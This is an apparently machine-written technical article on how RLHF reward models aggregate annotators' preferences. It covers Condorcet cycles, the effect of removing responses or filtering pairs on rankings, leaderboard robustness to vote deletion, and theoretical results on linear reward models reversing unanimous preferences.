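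In a second paper, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, the same five researchers (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked why RLHF works well in practice when Borda counting can pass over a Condorcet winner, and answered with the proof mentioned earlier, that training follows majorities when each pair has exactly one label. They consider the one-label assumption plausible because a second label for each pair would double the cost of annotation.

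Under their assumption, a response that wins all its comparisons ranks first, and it stays first when other responses are removed because it still wins all its remaining comparisons. In the earlier case where one randomly drawn annotator labels each pair of colours, R or B wins outright in 76% of draws, so removing other colours doesn't change the winner in those draws. In the other 24%, the three colours tie because B beats R, R beats G and G beats B. The majority preferences of all five annotators contain no cycle, so this one arises only because different people label different pairs.

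Whether such cycles occur in practice depends on who labels which pairs. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a process in which each labeller ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks the whole set consistently, the labels cannot form a cycle and no removal can change the order of the remaining responses. Xiao and colleagues allow for cycles because they know of no requirement that a labeller's choices form a strict ranking. If different people label different pairs, cycles can appear even when each person's preferences are consistent.

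The two papers are compatible because they use "majority" differently. Liu and colleagues count the votes of several people who each rank every response, while in Xiao and colleagues' setting one person's label decides each pair. In the colour draws, R is a stable winner 40% of the time even though three of the five annotators prefer B, so stability under removal is not evidence that most people agree with the result. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", attribute it to the cost of labels, and suggest a different loss for data with several labels per pair.

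There appears to be no published count of how often majority preferences form cycles when people judge responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but its candidates are language models and its "voters" are measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length. It counts a subject as cyclic if any three of six measurements produce a cycle among any three models. This high rate is a poor guide to human judgments because measurements of speed and accuracy often conflict and the search covers many combinations.

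An auditor with several labels per pair could measure the rate directly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* defines a cycle with a minimum margin, in which each of the three majorities must exceed one half by a chosen amount. A margin of 10 percentage points, for example, would exclude any cycle that depends on a 52 to 48 split. The minimum margin is especially useful with small samples, where the observed majority on a nearly even pair can easily differ from the true one.

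### Deleting votes and models from leaderboards

The closest large-scale tests use public leaderboards, which rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes. Each language model's score combines its answers to many prompts, whereas a reward model compares individual responses to the same prompt.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose deletion would change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. They checked the closest pairs of models first.

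| Leaderboard, with human votes | Votes deleted | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. The new leader had lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes matter because, under the removal formula, a leader's score depends on its results against weak opponents as well as against its closest rival. MT-bench was much more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions.

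They refitted the scores after each deletion, so the changes they report are definite. Their search can still miss a smaller set of votes that would change a ranking, so finding none does not prove that the ranking is robust. They also found that rankings based on bootstrap confidence intervals could change after a few deletions. A bootstrap measures how much results vary between random samples, while their search looks for the most damaging deletion. An auditor worried about a filter that targets particular votes needs both the bootstrap and the search.

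That test dropped votes but kept every model on the leaderboard, which resembles pair filtering. Fleisig and colleagues came closer to testing removal. Using about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models, they removed whole families of models, such as all the Claude models, and refitted the scores. They then compared the order of the remaining models with the order of those same models in the full ranking, so any difference was a change in their relative order.

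Including or excluding a family moved other models by up to four places in the ranking. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this movement. Some models rose more when the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families were present than random removals could produce.

For 42% of the models, the presence of one particular competitor also raised their position by at least one place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had taken part in the most comparisons, had the strongest effects. Including it moved six other models up one to three places. For 38% of models, including or removing one competitor had a larger effect than removing an equal number of random votes, although the control used only five random trials per removed model.

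These changes can be anywhere in the ranking, not only in first place. The researchers also searched for the family or model with the largest effect on each position, so an ordinary filter might change the ranking less. Responses to a single prompt may be more or less stable than models on a leaderboard. A prompt with only a few labels is more sensitive to losing any one of them, but its best and second-best responses may be much further apart than two versions of GPT-4.

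## Checking how far the training data are from an election

The removal formula treats each prompt as a small election in which the same annotators judge every response and each response has its own reward. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* lists ways that RLHF differs from an election. An election normally has a fixed list of candidates, a complete ballot from each voter, one electorate for all the candidates and a single winner. Preference data often have none of these, and each difference limits what an auditor can learn by deleting a response.

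### The list of candidates stays open

The language model can write a response again after the developer deletes it from the training data, and the reward model will then have to score it. This differs from an election, where a candidate who withdraws can no longer win.

A removal test needs two lists, the responses used for training and the responses scored afterwards. If the developer removes a response before training, the reward model has no evidence about it but still gives it a score. A filter that deletes bad responses can therefore also delete the evidence that they are bad. The auditor should score the deleted responses with the refitted model and check whether any of them now comes first.

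*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* also counts each prompt-response pair as a candidate, because a single reward function has to score all of them. On this view, the training data are one very large election in which most candidates are never compared with each other, since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

### Most of each ballot is missing

Ranking four responses compares all six pairs, but an annotator in RLHF may judge only one pair. The missing comparisons can leave a removal test with no data. Suppose the five annotators compare R with G and B with G, but never R with B. R beats G five to zero and B beats G three to two, so R comes first. Removing G deletes every comparison. If each response has its own reward and training penalizes large rewards, R and B then tie at zero.

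The smallest case is a prompt with two responses and one label. Removing either response deletes the only comparison, so the prompt drops out of training. Only one response to that prompt remains, so the winner among the remaining responses cannot change. Any effect must appear on other prompts, which the removal formula does not cover.

Single labels also make the formula's inputs unreliable, because it counts one person's choice as a unanimous preference.

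### Different people judge different responses

In an election, the people who vote on one candidate also vote on the others, but in RLHF the annotators who judge one response may not judge the others. Suppose the two annotators who rank R first see only pairs that include G, while the other three judge every pair. Removing G then removes those two annotators from the data. The remaining labels all favor B over R, even though two of the five annotators prefer R. An auditor should therefore count both the annotators and the comparisons lost when a response is removed.

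This also invalidates the tighter version of the safety rule, which multiplies the removed share by P(X over Y). That version assumes each annotator has one consistent ranking of X, Y and the removed response z, but if one group compares X with z and another compares Y with z, no annotator's ranking links the two results. X might win every comparison with z and Y none, even if very few people prefer X to Y. The cautious version, which uses the whole removed share, still holds for the recorded win rates.

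### The output is a score for everything

An election only has to name a winner, but a reward model has to score any response, including those nobody has compared. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* divides this task into generalising from the judgments to new responses and deciding how to combine judgments that conflict. It finds that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalising.

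The paper rewrites three standard axioms for this setting. It represents each response as a list of numerical features and each annotator as a list of weights on those features. An annotator's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features. A margin m, which can be zero, excludes small differences from the axioms.

- Unanimity: if every annotator scores X more than m above Y, the reward of X must exceed the reward of Y by more than m.
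- Condorcet consistency: the same must hold if X leads Y by more than m on average across the population of annotators.
- Consistency: if the rule gives X a lead of more than m when applied to any sufficiently large group of annotators, it must do so for the whole population.

These axioms apply to responses and annotators that never appeared in training. The second axiom uses an average, so it can favor a response that most annotators score lower. If two annotators score R above B by 1 and three score B above R by 0.1, R is ahead by 0.34 on average, but B is the Condorcet winner in the ordinary sense because a majority prefers it.

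None of the three axioms concerns removal, but it is easy to write a similar condition that does. The condition compares a reward model fit on all the data with one fit without z. Whenever the first model scores X more than m above Y, the second must still score X above Y. An auditor can estimate how often a filter breaks this condition by scoring a sample of held-out responses with both models and counting the pairs that violate it. Checking only the winner would miss a removal that keeps the top response in place but reorders the other responses the policy might write.

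### One annotator can be enough for a reversal

So far each response has had its own reward. A real reward model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and calculates the reward from those numbers. In the simplest version the reward is linear, meaning the model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. All responses share the same weights, θ, so removing one response changes the best θ, which changes the rewards of all the others.

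A small example comes from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. It has one annotator, with weights v = (e, 1), and three responses:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0), c = (−d, d).

Here e is between 0 and 1, and d is much smaller than e. The annotator scores a at e, b at 0 and c at d(1 − e), and so ranks a over c over b. The developer fits θ = (θ₁, θ₂), constrained to length 1, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

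The reward of a is θ₁, that of b is 0 and that of c is d(θ₂ − θ₁). Training ranks c above b only if θ₂ is larger than θ₁, which on a circle of radius 1 keeps θ₁ below about 0.71. But a large θ₁ improves the fit of the comparisons a over b and a over c. The comparison between c and b hardly affects the loss, because they are so close together that no permitted θ can separate them by much. As d shrinks, the best θ approaches (1, 0), which ranks b above c.

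With e = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the best θ is about (0.998, 0.055), with a loss of 1.34. The annotator's weights, scaled to length 1, rank all three responses correctly, but their loss is 1.68.

Now remove a. Only the preference for c over b remains, and its loss is

log(1 + exp(−d(θ₂ − θ₁))).

This is smallest where θ₂ − θ₁ is largest, at θ = (−1, 1)/√2, or about (−0.71, 0.71). The reward of c is then d√2, higher than b's reward of 0.

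| Response | Annotator's score | Reward with a in the data | Reward after removing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

The order of b and c has flipped, even though there is only one annotator. The removal formula would have classified this deletion as safe. With one consistent ranking, c does at least as well as b against every opponent, so if each response had its own reward, no removal could reverse their order.

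The refitted model orders b and c correctly but puts a, the annotator's favourite, last. If the developer had removed a for being too long, for example, and the policy later produced it, the reward model would steer the policy away from the best of the three responses.

If the length of θ were not fixed, training could multiply v by an ever larger number, push the loss towards zero and rank everything correctly. Fixing the length is less artificial than it may look, because disagreement among several annotators imposes a similar limit, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out. If some prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, the loss contains both log(1 + exp(−t)) and log(1 + exp(t)), where t is X's reward minus Y's. Their sum grows as t moves away from zero in either direction, so θ cannot grow freely. A penalty on large parameters has the same effect.

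### A surviving winner can lose its place

In that example the developer removed the winner, a, so the flip between b and c does not violate contraction consistency. A second example, also with one annotator, does violate it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy devised its four responses in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) to test a step in their method. Each response has a single feature, and the four values are −3, −2, −1 and 60. The annotator's order, from best to worst, is −1, −2, 60, −3.

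The reward is θ times the feature, so it can only rise or fall along the line and can produce only two of the 24 possible rankings. Fitting all six comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss gives θ of about −0.010. The two comparisons that the response at 60 loses pull θ down, and the one it wins pulls θ up. The other three are between responses too close together to matter much. Because θ is negative, the response at −3 wins, although the annotator ranks it last.

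When response 60 is removed, the three remaining comparisons all favour a positive θ, so the winner becomes −1, the annotator's first choice. The first fit needs no limit on θ. In the second fit, θ would grow indefinitely without a penalty, but any positive value gives the same order.

This removal corrects the ranking, but removing a distant response can make the ranking worse if that response had kept θ in a good direction. An auditor who sees the winner change still has to check both winners against the annotators' judgments.

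### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

When each response has its own reward and every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model never ranks Y above X if every annotator prefers X. This property, Pareto optimality, also holds for a Borda count. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward can violate it, even when the developer has every annotator's complete ranking and each ranking comes from a linear reward.

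Their construction starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of the annotators rank a over b over c, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best θ is about (0.47, 0), which gives the second feature no weight and the three responses rewards of 0.94, 0.47 and 0.

Ge and colleagues then add a slightly shifted copy of each response. The important copy is c′, a copy of c placed at (−0.01, 0.005). Every annotator can prefer c′ to c. The larger group might have weights of (1, 4) and value the small gain in the second feature, while the smaller group might have weights of (−1, 0) and like the small loss in the first. But θ is still close to (0.47, 0), so c′ gets a slightly lower reward than c.

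The unanimous vote for c′ cannot prevent this, because the two responses are so close together that their comparison adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the loss whichever is ahead. Turning θ far enough to put c′ first would make the fit to the other comparisons much worse. The same example also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to reproduce a ranking that agrees with every majority preference. The larger group's ranking agrees with all of them, but the reward model does not reproduce it.

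The published proof assigns weights of (1, 1) to the larger group, but these would rank c above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it does not affect the theorem. Weights such as (1, 4) give the required ranking.

The theorem covers most convex losses, including the hinge loss. Ge and colleagues also show that fitting a linear reward to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must still sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking one place at a time, choosing the response with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. They did not study removing responses, and a response's Copeland score depends on which opponents are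 present.

Hollender and Kraiczy observe that one copy is enough to cause the failure, so the effect of a removal is easy to test. With a, b, c and c′ in the data, θ is about (0.36, 0.17), and c′ again scores just below c. If the developer removes a, two features can produce any set of reward gaps among the remaining three responses. The trained rewards can then match the unanimous vote, and c′ scores about 1.6 above c.

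θ has to grow to about (−107, 108) to produce a gap that wide between two nearly identical responses. The same θ gives the deleted response a reward of about −105, although two thirds of the annotators ranked it first. A large enough penalty on θ prevents this, but it also leaves c′ below c. Whether the removal changes the order therefore depends on the regularisation setting. The penalty could not change the order if each response had a separate reward.

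### More flexible models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy studied mathematically whether two kinds of model more flexible than a linear reward would solve the problem. The first kind allows polynomials up to a fixed degree, which can include squares and products of the features. For every degree, there is a data set with only two features and three annotators on which the best polynomial reverses a unanimous preference and breaks majority consistency.

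The second kind is a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. For any width of at least two, they construct data on which the best network reverses a unanimous preference, provided each parameter is restricted to a suitable finite range.

Both proofs start with a model and then construct data on which it fails. For a model of degree n, the construction needs n(n + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10. For the networks, the number of responses grows with the cube of the width. The proofs do not show that every model fails on a given data set, because failure depends on how flexible the model is relative to the number of responses it has to fit. If a model is flexible enough to give each response in the data its own reward, the fitted order is the Borda order again and the removal formula applies.

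At least in theory, changing the data works better than changing the model. Hollender and Kraiczy treat a comparison as an arrow from one response's embedding to the other's. For a linear annotator, the arrow's direction determines which response the annotator prefers, and its length affects how much the comparison influences θ. They prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the arrows point evenly in all directions, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different directions of preference. If the directions are even but the lengths vary with direction, a response that every annotator prefers to another can still rank below it.

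The lengths of the arrows explain much of the one-annotator example, where the arrows between a and the other two responses are at least seven times as long as the arrow between b and c. Scaling all three arrows to length 1 leaves b and c nearly tied, with c slightly ahead, as the annotator prefers.

Even ideal data do not restore majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable in this setting. If a share p of annotators have one preference direction and the rest have another, the axiom makes the output jump from the second direction to the first as p passes one half, where a compromise might be better. Their paper proves that reweighting the loss cannot enforce majority consistency, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes their work as showing that reweighting can enforce both axioms.

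Neither result guarantees stability under removal. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, in which a single response has no weight. In a finite data set, removing a response deletes every arrow that starts or ends there, and these may all point in roughly the same direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking for imbalances by scaling the arrows to equal length and running a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. An auditor can run this check before and after filtering. If filtering makes the spread much less even, a full refit is warranted, even if the removal formula shows no problem on any prompt.

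### Violations in real deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often linear rewards violate such preferences in practice. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of the 2,710 small elections in the data set, five people ranked four of these statements. For each trial, the researchers drew 500 elections and turned each of their 2,000 statements into an embedding of 768 numbers.

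The researchers compared an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model with a method that adds an individual correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward. The corrected rewards must respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference, except the majority preferences that the method must drop to break cycles. Among the solutions that meet these requirements, the method looks for one with small corrections and a linear part that makes few mistakes by itself. The comparison used only the linear part, because new responses have no calculated corrections.

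| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley-Terry | Slack method, linear part |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| Total | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% improvement in the total, which is the difference in percentage points. Violations fell by about 92% relative to the Bradley-Terry figure.

The slack method shows that a linear reward could satisfy nearly all these preferences, so the features are not the main obstacle. Part of the Bradley-Terry model's 22.71% is expected, because the model follows average win rates instead of majorities. But with a separate reward for each response, it would not reverse any unanimous preferences, so the 2.24% reversed here comes from sharing parameters across responses, unless the optimiser stopped early.

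The researchers counted violations on the same preferences they used for fitting, so an auditor cannot tell from the results how well either model ranks new statements. They also did not remove responses and refit, so the results do not show whether a method that respects more of the recorded majorities would be more stable or less stable when responses are removed.

### What the embedding hides

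An embedding also determines which responses the reward model can score differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* starts with the same two-to-one majority cycle as before, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Two features can describe the responses, with X as (1, 0), Y as (0, 1) and Z as (1, 1). If the model receives only the first feature, X and Z are identical inputs and must get the same score. If it receives both, it can give all three different scores, but no three scores can fit the cycle.

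The paper proves that the extra loss, compared with predicting every preference probability perfectly, is the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as identical, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single scale can reproduce. Adding detail to the embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because it reveals preference cycles that the coarser embedding hid.

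The effect of removing a response also depends on how much detail the reward model uses. When it uses only the first feature, X and Z together win half their comparisons with Y, so all three responses tie. If the developer removes Z from the training data, X scores log 2, or about 0.69, above Y. Z has the same first feature as X, so it gets the same score. Removing Z therefore raises its score above Y's, although two thirds of annotators prefer Y to Z.

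The researchers measured both parts of the loss on synthetic data and on human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added embedding dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

If a larger embedding contains all the information in a smaller one, a model that uses the larger one can ignore the extra information. Its lowest possible loss therefore cannot be higher when rewards are unrestricted and fitting is perfect, so a rise in the total must come from limits on the rewards or from imperfect fitting. That last finding also does not justify choosing a coarse embedding to hide cycles. If two responses share a score only because the model cannot tell them apart, a removal test on that model may look stable while the annotators' preferences still form a cycle.

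### How much carries over to large reward models

The linear results apply most directly when the developer freezes a language model and trains only a final linear layer on its embeddings. Ge and colleagues use this case to justify their assumption. Developers typically train the embedding along with the final layer, so removing a response can change the features as well as the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that the failures they identify extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

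A linear reward is less restrictive when embeddings are large. Nasipuri and colleagues show that it can produce any ranking if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features and the embeddings have no special alignment. Under the same conditions, it can also produce any set of reward gaps, so the linear restriction does no harm unless a penalty limits the weights. With 768 features, the responses to one prompt fall well within this limit, but the responses to thousands of prompts together exceed it. Interference is therefore more likely to come from responses to other prompts than from other responses to the same prompt, which is a reason to check whether winners change on prompts that the filter never touched.

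The constructed failures also show only that a reversal can happen, not how often it does. They place responses at exact positions, often with copies that differ by a tiny amount. Unanimity becomes rarer as more people judge each pair, and Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when they are a large crowd. The deliberation data suggest that linear models do reverse some unanimous preferences on real text, but this is one data set with five people per question. None of these papers measures how often a removal changes the winner in a large reward model.

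An auditor can still find out where an observed change comes from. The first step is to freeze the embedding and fit only the final layer twice, with and without the removed responses, using the same penalty on squared weights. Each fit has a single best solution, so random seeds cannot explain a difference. If the winner changes here but the removal formula predicted no change, the likely causes are shared weights or uneven sampling of pairs. Fitting a separate reward for each response to the same comparisons will distinguish between them. If the winner changes only when the whole network is trained, and does so with several seeds, the embedding has probably changed.

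## Choosing what to filter and when

A removal test shows what a filter has already done, but a developer can also choose filters that are less likely to change the winner. The choice depends on what a filter deletes (responses, whole pairs or only some of the votes on a pair) and whether it runs before or after annotation.

Several of the pipelines below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO minimises the same logistic loss as reward-model training, with a reward implied by the policy's probabilities, so the choice of pairs matters for the same reasons.

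### What documented pipelines discard

Safety filters usually come first. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a data set of 40,476 human-labelled pairs. Before annotation, they used automated and manual checks to discard tasks with harmful content, profanity or personal information. There is a strong case for filtering this early, because annotators never have to read the material. Each prompt had only two responses, so discarding an unsafe response meant discarding the whole prompt. Discarding a prompt cannot change which of its responses wins, but it leaves the reward model with no comparisons involving that kind of text.

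Broken text can also be filtered early. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) discards responses that repeat themselves in loops or mix languages. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is less strict with its eight candidates per input. It allows a degenerate candidate to be the rejected response but never the chosen one, which keeps the evidence that such text is bad. If the broken response loses every comparison and annotators compare it with all the others equally often, it adds zero to every gap in the removal formula, so the others keep the same order with or without it.

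A general quality threshold is riskier. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the open Olmo models, says that upgrading both the AI judge and the models that wrote the responses produced worse preference data. The developers suspected that the chosen and rejected responses had become too similar. They then added responses from weaker models to every judged set and used the worst one as the rejected response. The new pairs clearly beat the old data.

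A related experiment used answers from a large model as the chosen responses. Fine-tuning on those answers alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which trained on the contrast between the same kind of answers and those of a much weaker model, raised it to 72.9. A quality filter would discard the weaker model's answers first.

A developer who pairs only the best and worst of eight judged responses discards the other six and keeps one of 28 possible pairs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also requires the two scores to differ by more than 0.2, and drops the input if no pair qualifies. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* keeps up to four pairs per prompt, choosing those with the widest margins, and uses each response at most twice to prevent overfitting.

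Other filters apply to the pair itself. *Olmo 3* keeps only chat pairs whose responses differ in length by at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers and the policy then learns to be wordy.

Researchers have dropped near-ties since at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which a crowdworker chose the weakest available level of preference (reported in *Decoding Alignment*, 2025). The usual argument is that weak preferences are mostly noise. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read text from images, adds that two similar responses can push training in conflicting directions. It filters out pairs in which both responses are poor, but describes pairs in which one is much better than the other as valuable.

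Wang and colleagues filter response pairs by how closely annotators agree. Three to five annotators rate each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers discard the pair if any annotator calls both responses invalid. Otherwise, they keep the three ratings closest to each other and discard the pair if those differ by more than 2. They then average the three ratings for each remaining pair. If the average rounds to zero, they publish the pair but don't use it to train the reward model.

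Keeping only the three closest ratings can make divided annotators look unanimous. Suppose five annotators compare R with B, and all of them rate 2 or −2. The three who prefer B give the same rating, so the filter drops the two ratings that favor R, and B's majority rises from 60% to 100%. The same happens between B and G, so the developer ends up with majority labels, and B wins instead of R.

How many pairs to drop is partly an empirical question. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trains on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion. Discarding the closest 90% of pairs sharply reduced performance on both of the paper's benchmarks, so some difficult pairs are worth keeping.

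*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) mostly avoids a threshold by training on the share of votes each response receives, and discards only exact 50–50 splits. Even those splits carry information, because they pull the two rewards together in a Bradley-Terry fit.

### Filtering labels that look wrong

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. In the large automatic stage, they kept a pair if their best reward model so far agreed with its label. If the model disagreed, a group of language models decided, guided by similar pairs that people had checked. They also ran a separate check with a reward model trained only on human-verified data.

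Their experiments support careful curation. With an early version of the data, training on 12 million extra uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the starting one. In one round of curation, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) similarly argues for filtering by reward, because it found that a noticeable share of labels in open DPO data sets contradict an independent reward model. But a label that contradicts the model can be either a mistake or a minority preference.

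Suppose a developer fits a reward model to the colour votes, gets the order R, B, G, and then deletes every vote that disagrees with it. This removes three votes for B over R and two for G over B. The ten remaining votes all agree with the order, so refitting gives the same ranking, with no record that anyone disagreed.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared thirteen ways of cleaning preference data by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned set. One method checks each label against six public reward models and treats the label as wrong if more than half disagree with it. The developer can then remove the pair or flip its label. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's responses.

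| Data set | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal after a majority vote had the highest average score on all four data sets. Some of that gain may be circular, since reward models both chose the data and scored the results. Flipping did worse than removing on every data set and worse than no cleaning on three.

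Liu, Zeng and colleagues had more success with flipping. When they added flipped pairs from their discarded pool, the average score of their largest model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Their labels had been checked more thoroughly, which may be why flipping worked better for them.

None of these reports and benchmarks measures how often filtering changes the top response to a prompt, so a developer who wants that rate has to measure it. They report benchmark scores, win rates and average rewards, all of which can improve while the top response changes on many prompts.

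### Why dropping pairs differs from removing a response

Rewards are guaranteed to rank responses by Borda score only if every response is compared with the same mix of opponents. Removing G from the colours preserves that balance, but dropping only some of G's comparisons does not. Training still matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, but only on the retained pairs, so a response with easy opponents can win more often than another and still get a lower reward.

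The table shows what happens to the five annotators' fifteen comparisons. The last column uses the earlier penalty of λ = 0.1 on a loss that sums the proportions for each pair.

| Filter | Wins of R, B and G | Winner | Fit without a penalty | Rewards of R, B and G with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs kept | 7 of 10, 6 of 10, 2 of 10 | R | R leads B by 0.31 | 0.52, 0.26, −0.78 |
| Drop R–G | 2 of 5, 6 of 10, 2 of 5 | B | B leads both by 0.41 | −0.12, 0.24, −0.12 |
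| Drop B–G | 7 of 10, 3 of 5, 0 of 5 | B | B leads R by 0.41, G falls without limit | 0.59, 0.71, −1.30 |
| Drop R–B | 5 of 5, 3 of 5, 2 of 10 | R | R rises without limit | 1.17, −0.32, −0.85 |
| Keep pairs with at least 70% agreement | 5 of 5, none, 0 of 5 | R | R and G move apart without limit, B has no defined reward | 1.06, 0, −1.06 |

Dropping the B–G comparisons produces the clearest disagreement with the Borda score. R wins 70% of its retained comparisons and B wins 60%, but the fitted reward model ranks B first. B's only remaining opponent is R, so the model can fit B's three-to-two win exactly. R's five wins over G lower G's fitted reward without raising R's relative to B's.

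That result also depends on the regularisation penalty, λ. If λ rises above about 0.22, R overtakes B, whereas no value of λ could change the order when all pairs were kept. A developer who drops pairs therefore has to treat λ as part of the voting rule.

The agreement threshold deletes both three-to-two pairs, which are the only pairs that include B. The filtered data therefore contain no judgment about B, although three of the five annotators put it first. B's reward of zero comes entirely from the penalty, and R wins only by beating G.

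Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general result behind the table. They start from whatever preference proportions the data contain, without assuming that true rewards produced them. They prove that, up to constants, the Bradley-Terry loss is

the average, over retained pairs, of KL(recorded preference, predicted preference),

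where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears. A dropped pair has a weight of zero, so nothing in the loss checks the model's prediction for it. In the row without R–B, the model confidently ranks R above B although most annotators disagree.

The formula also distinguishes between two kinds of filtering. Deleting a whole pair doesn't change the recorded proportions for the other pairs, whereas deleting only the votes that contradict a reward model's predictions shifts the proportions for each affected pair towards unanimity.

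The paper also shows when rewards can reproduce the proportions exactly. It is enough that, for a given prompt, the process that produces the chosen response is independent of the one that produces the rejected response. The fitted reward is then

log(chance of appearing as the chosen response / chance of appearing as the rejected response).

A developer can make the chosen and rejected responses independent by taking the chosen ones from one generator and the rejected ones from another. They are far from independent if, for example, someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

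If no set of rewards can reproduce the preference proportions, more data won't remove the mismatch. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no rewards fitted them exactly, but kept the best-fitting rewards the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training got close to those rewards for both the original and altered sets. The average error in the predicted preferences was still 6.6 percentage points for the altered set, compared with 2.8 for the original.

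With limited data, margin and connectivity also matter. The margin is the gap between the rewards of two responses. When it is wide, their ranking stays correct despite more estimation error. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in later use. When each response has its own reward, connectivity is equivalent to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. This value is zero when the graph is split into separate parts.

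If the weights of the retained pairs add up to 1, the graph of colours has a Fiedler value of 1 with all three pairs, 0.5 with any two, and 0 after the agreement filter. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the Fiedler value, so an auditor can treat a sharp fall in that value as a warning before looking at any rewards.

To test both quantities on real data, the researchers trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Models trained on SHP, a set of preferences from online forums, had smaller margins than those trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF (8.8 against 10.8) but about 4.6 times the connectivity, and were more accurate (78.4% against 74.0%). Training on UltraFeedback worked best, at 82.2%, with the widest margins and the second-highest connectivity. In synthetic tests, low connectivity reliably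 predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee accuracy.

### What best-of-N pairs teach a reward model

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt from a base distribution, usually a language model, and pairs the best with a rejected response. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. They assume that every response has a true reward and that the judge always identifies the best response, so there are no conflicting tastes.

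The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response comes from a fresh draw. The learned reward is then, apart from a constant,

log(chance of being the best of N / chance of appearing in a single draw).

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N responses, the denominator becomes its probability of being the worst in that set. Both versions rank all responses correctly.

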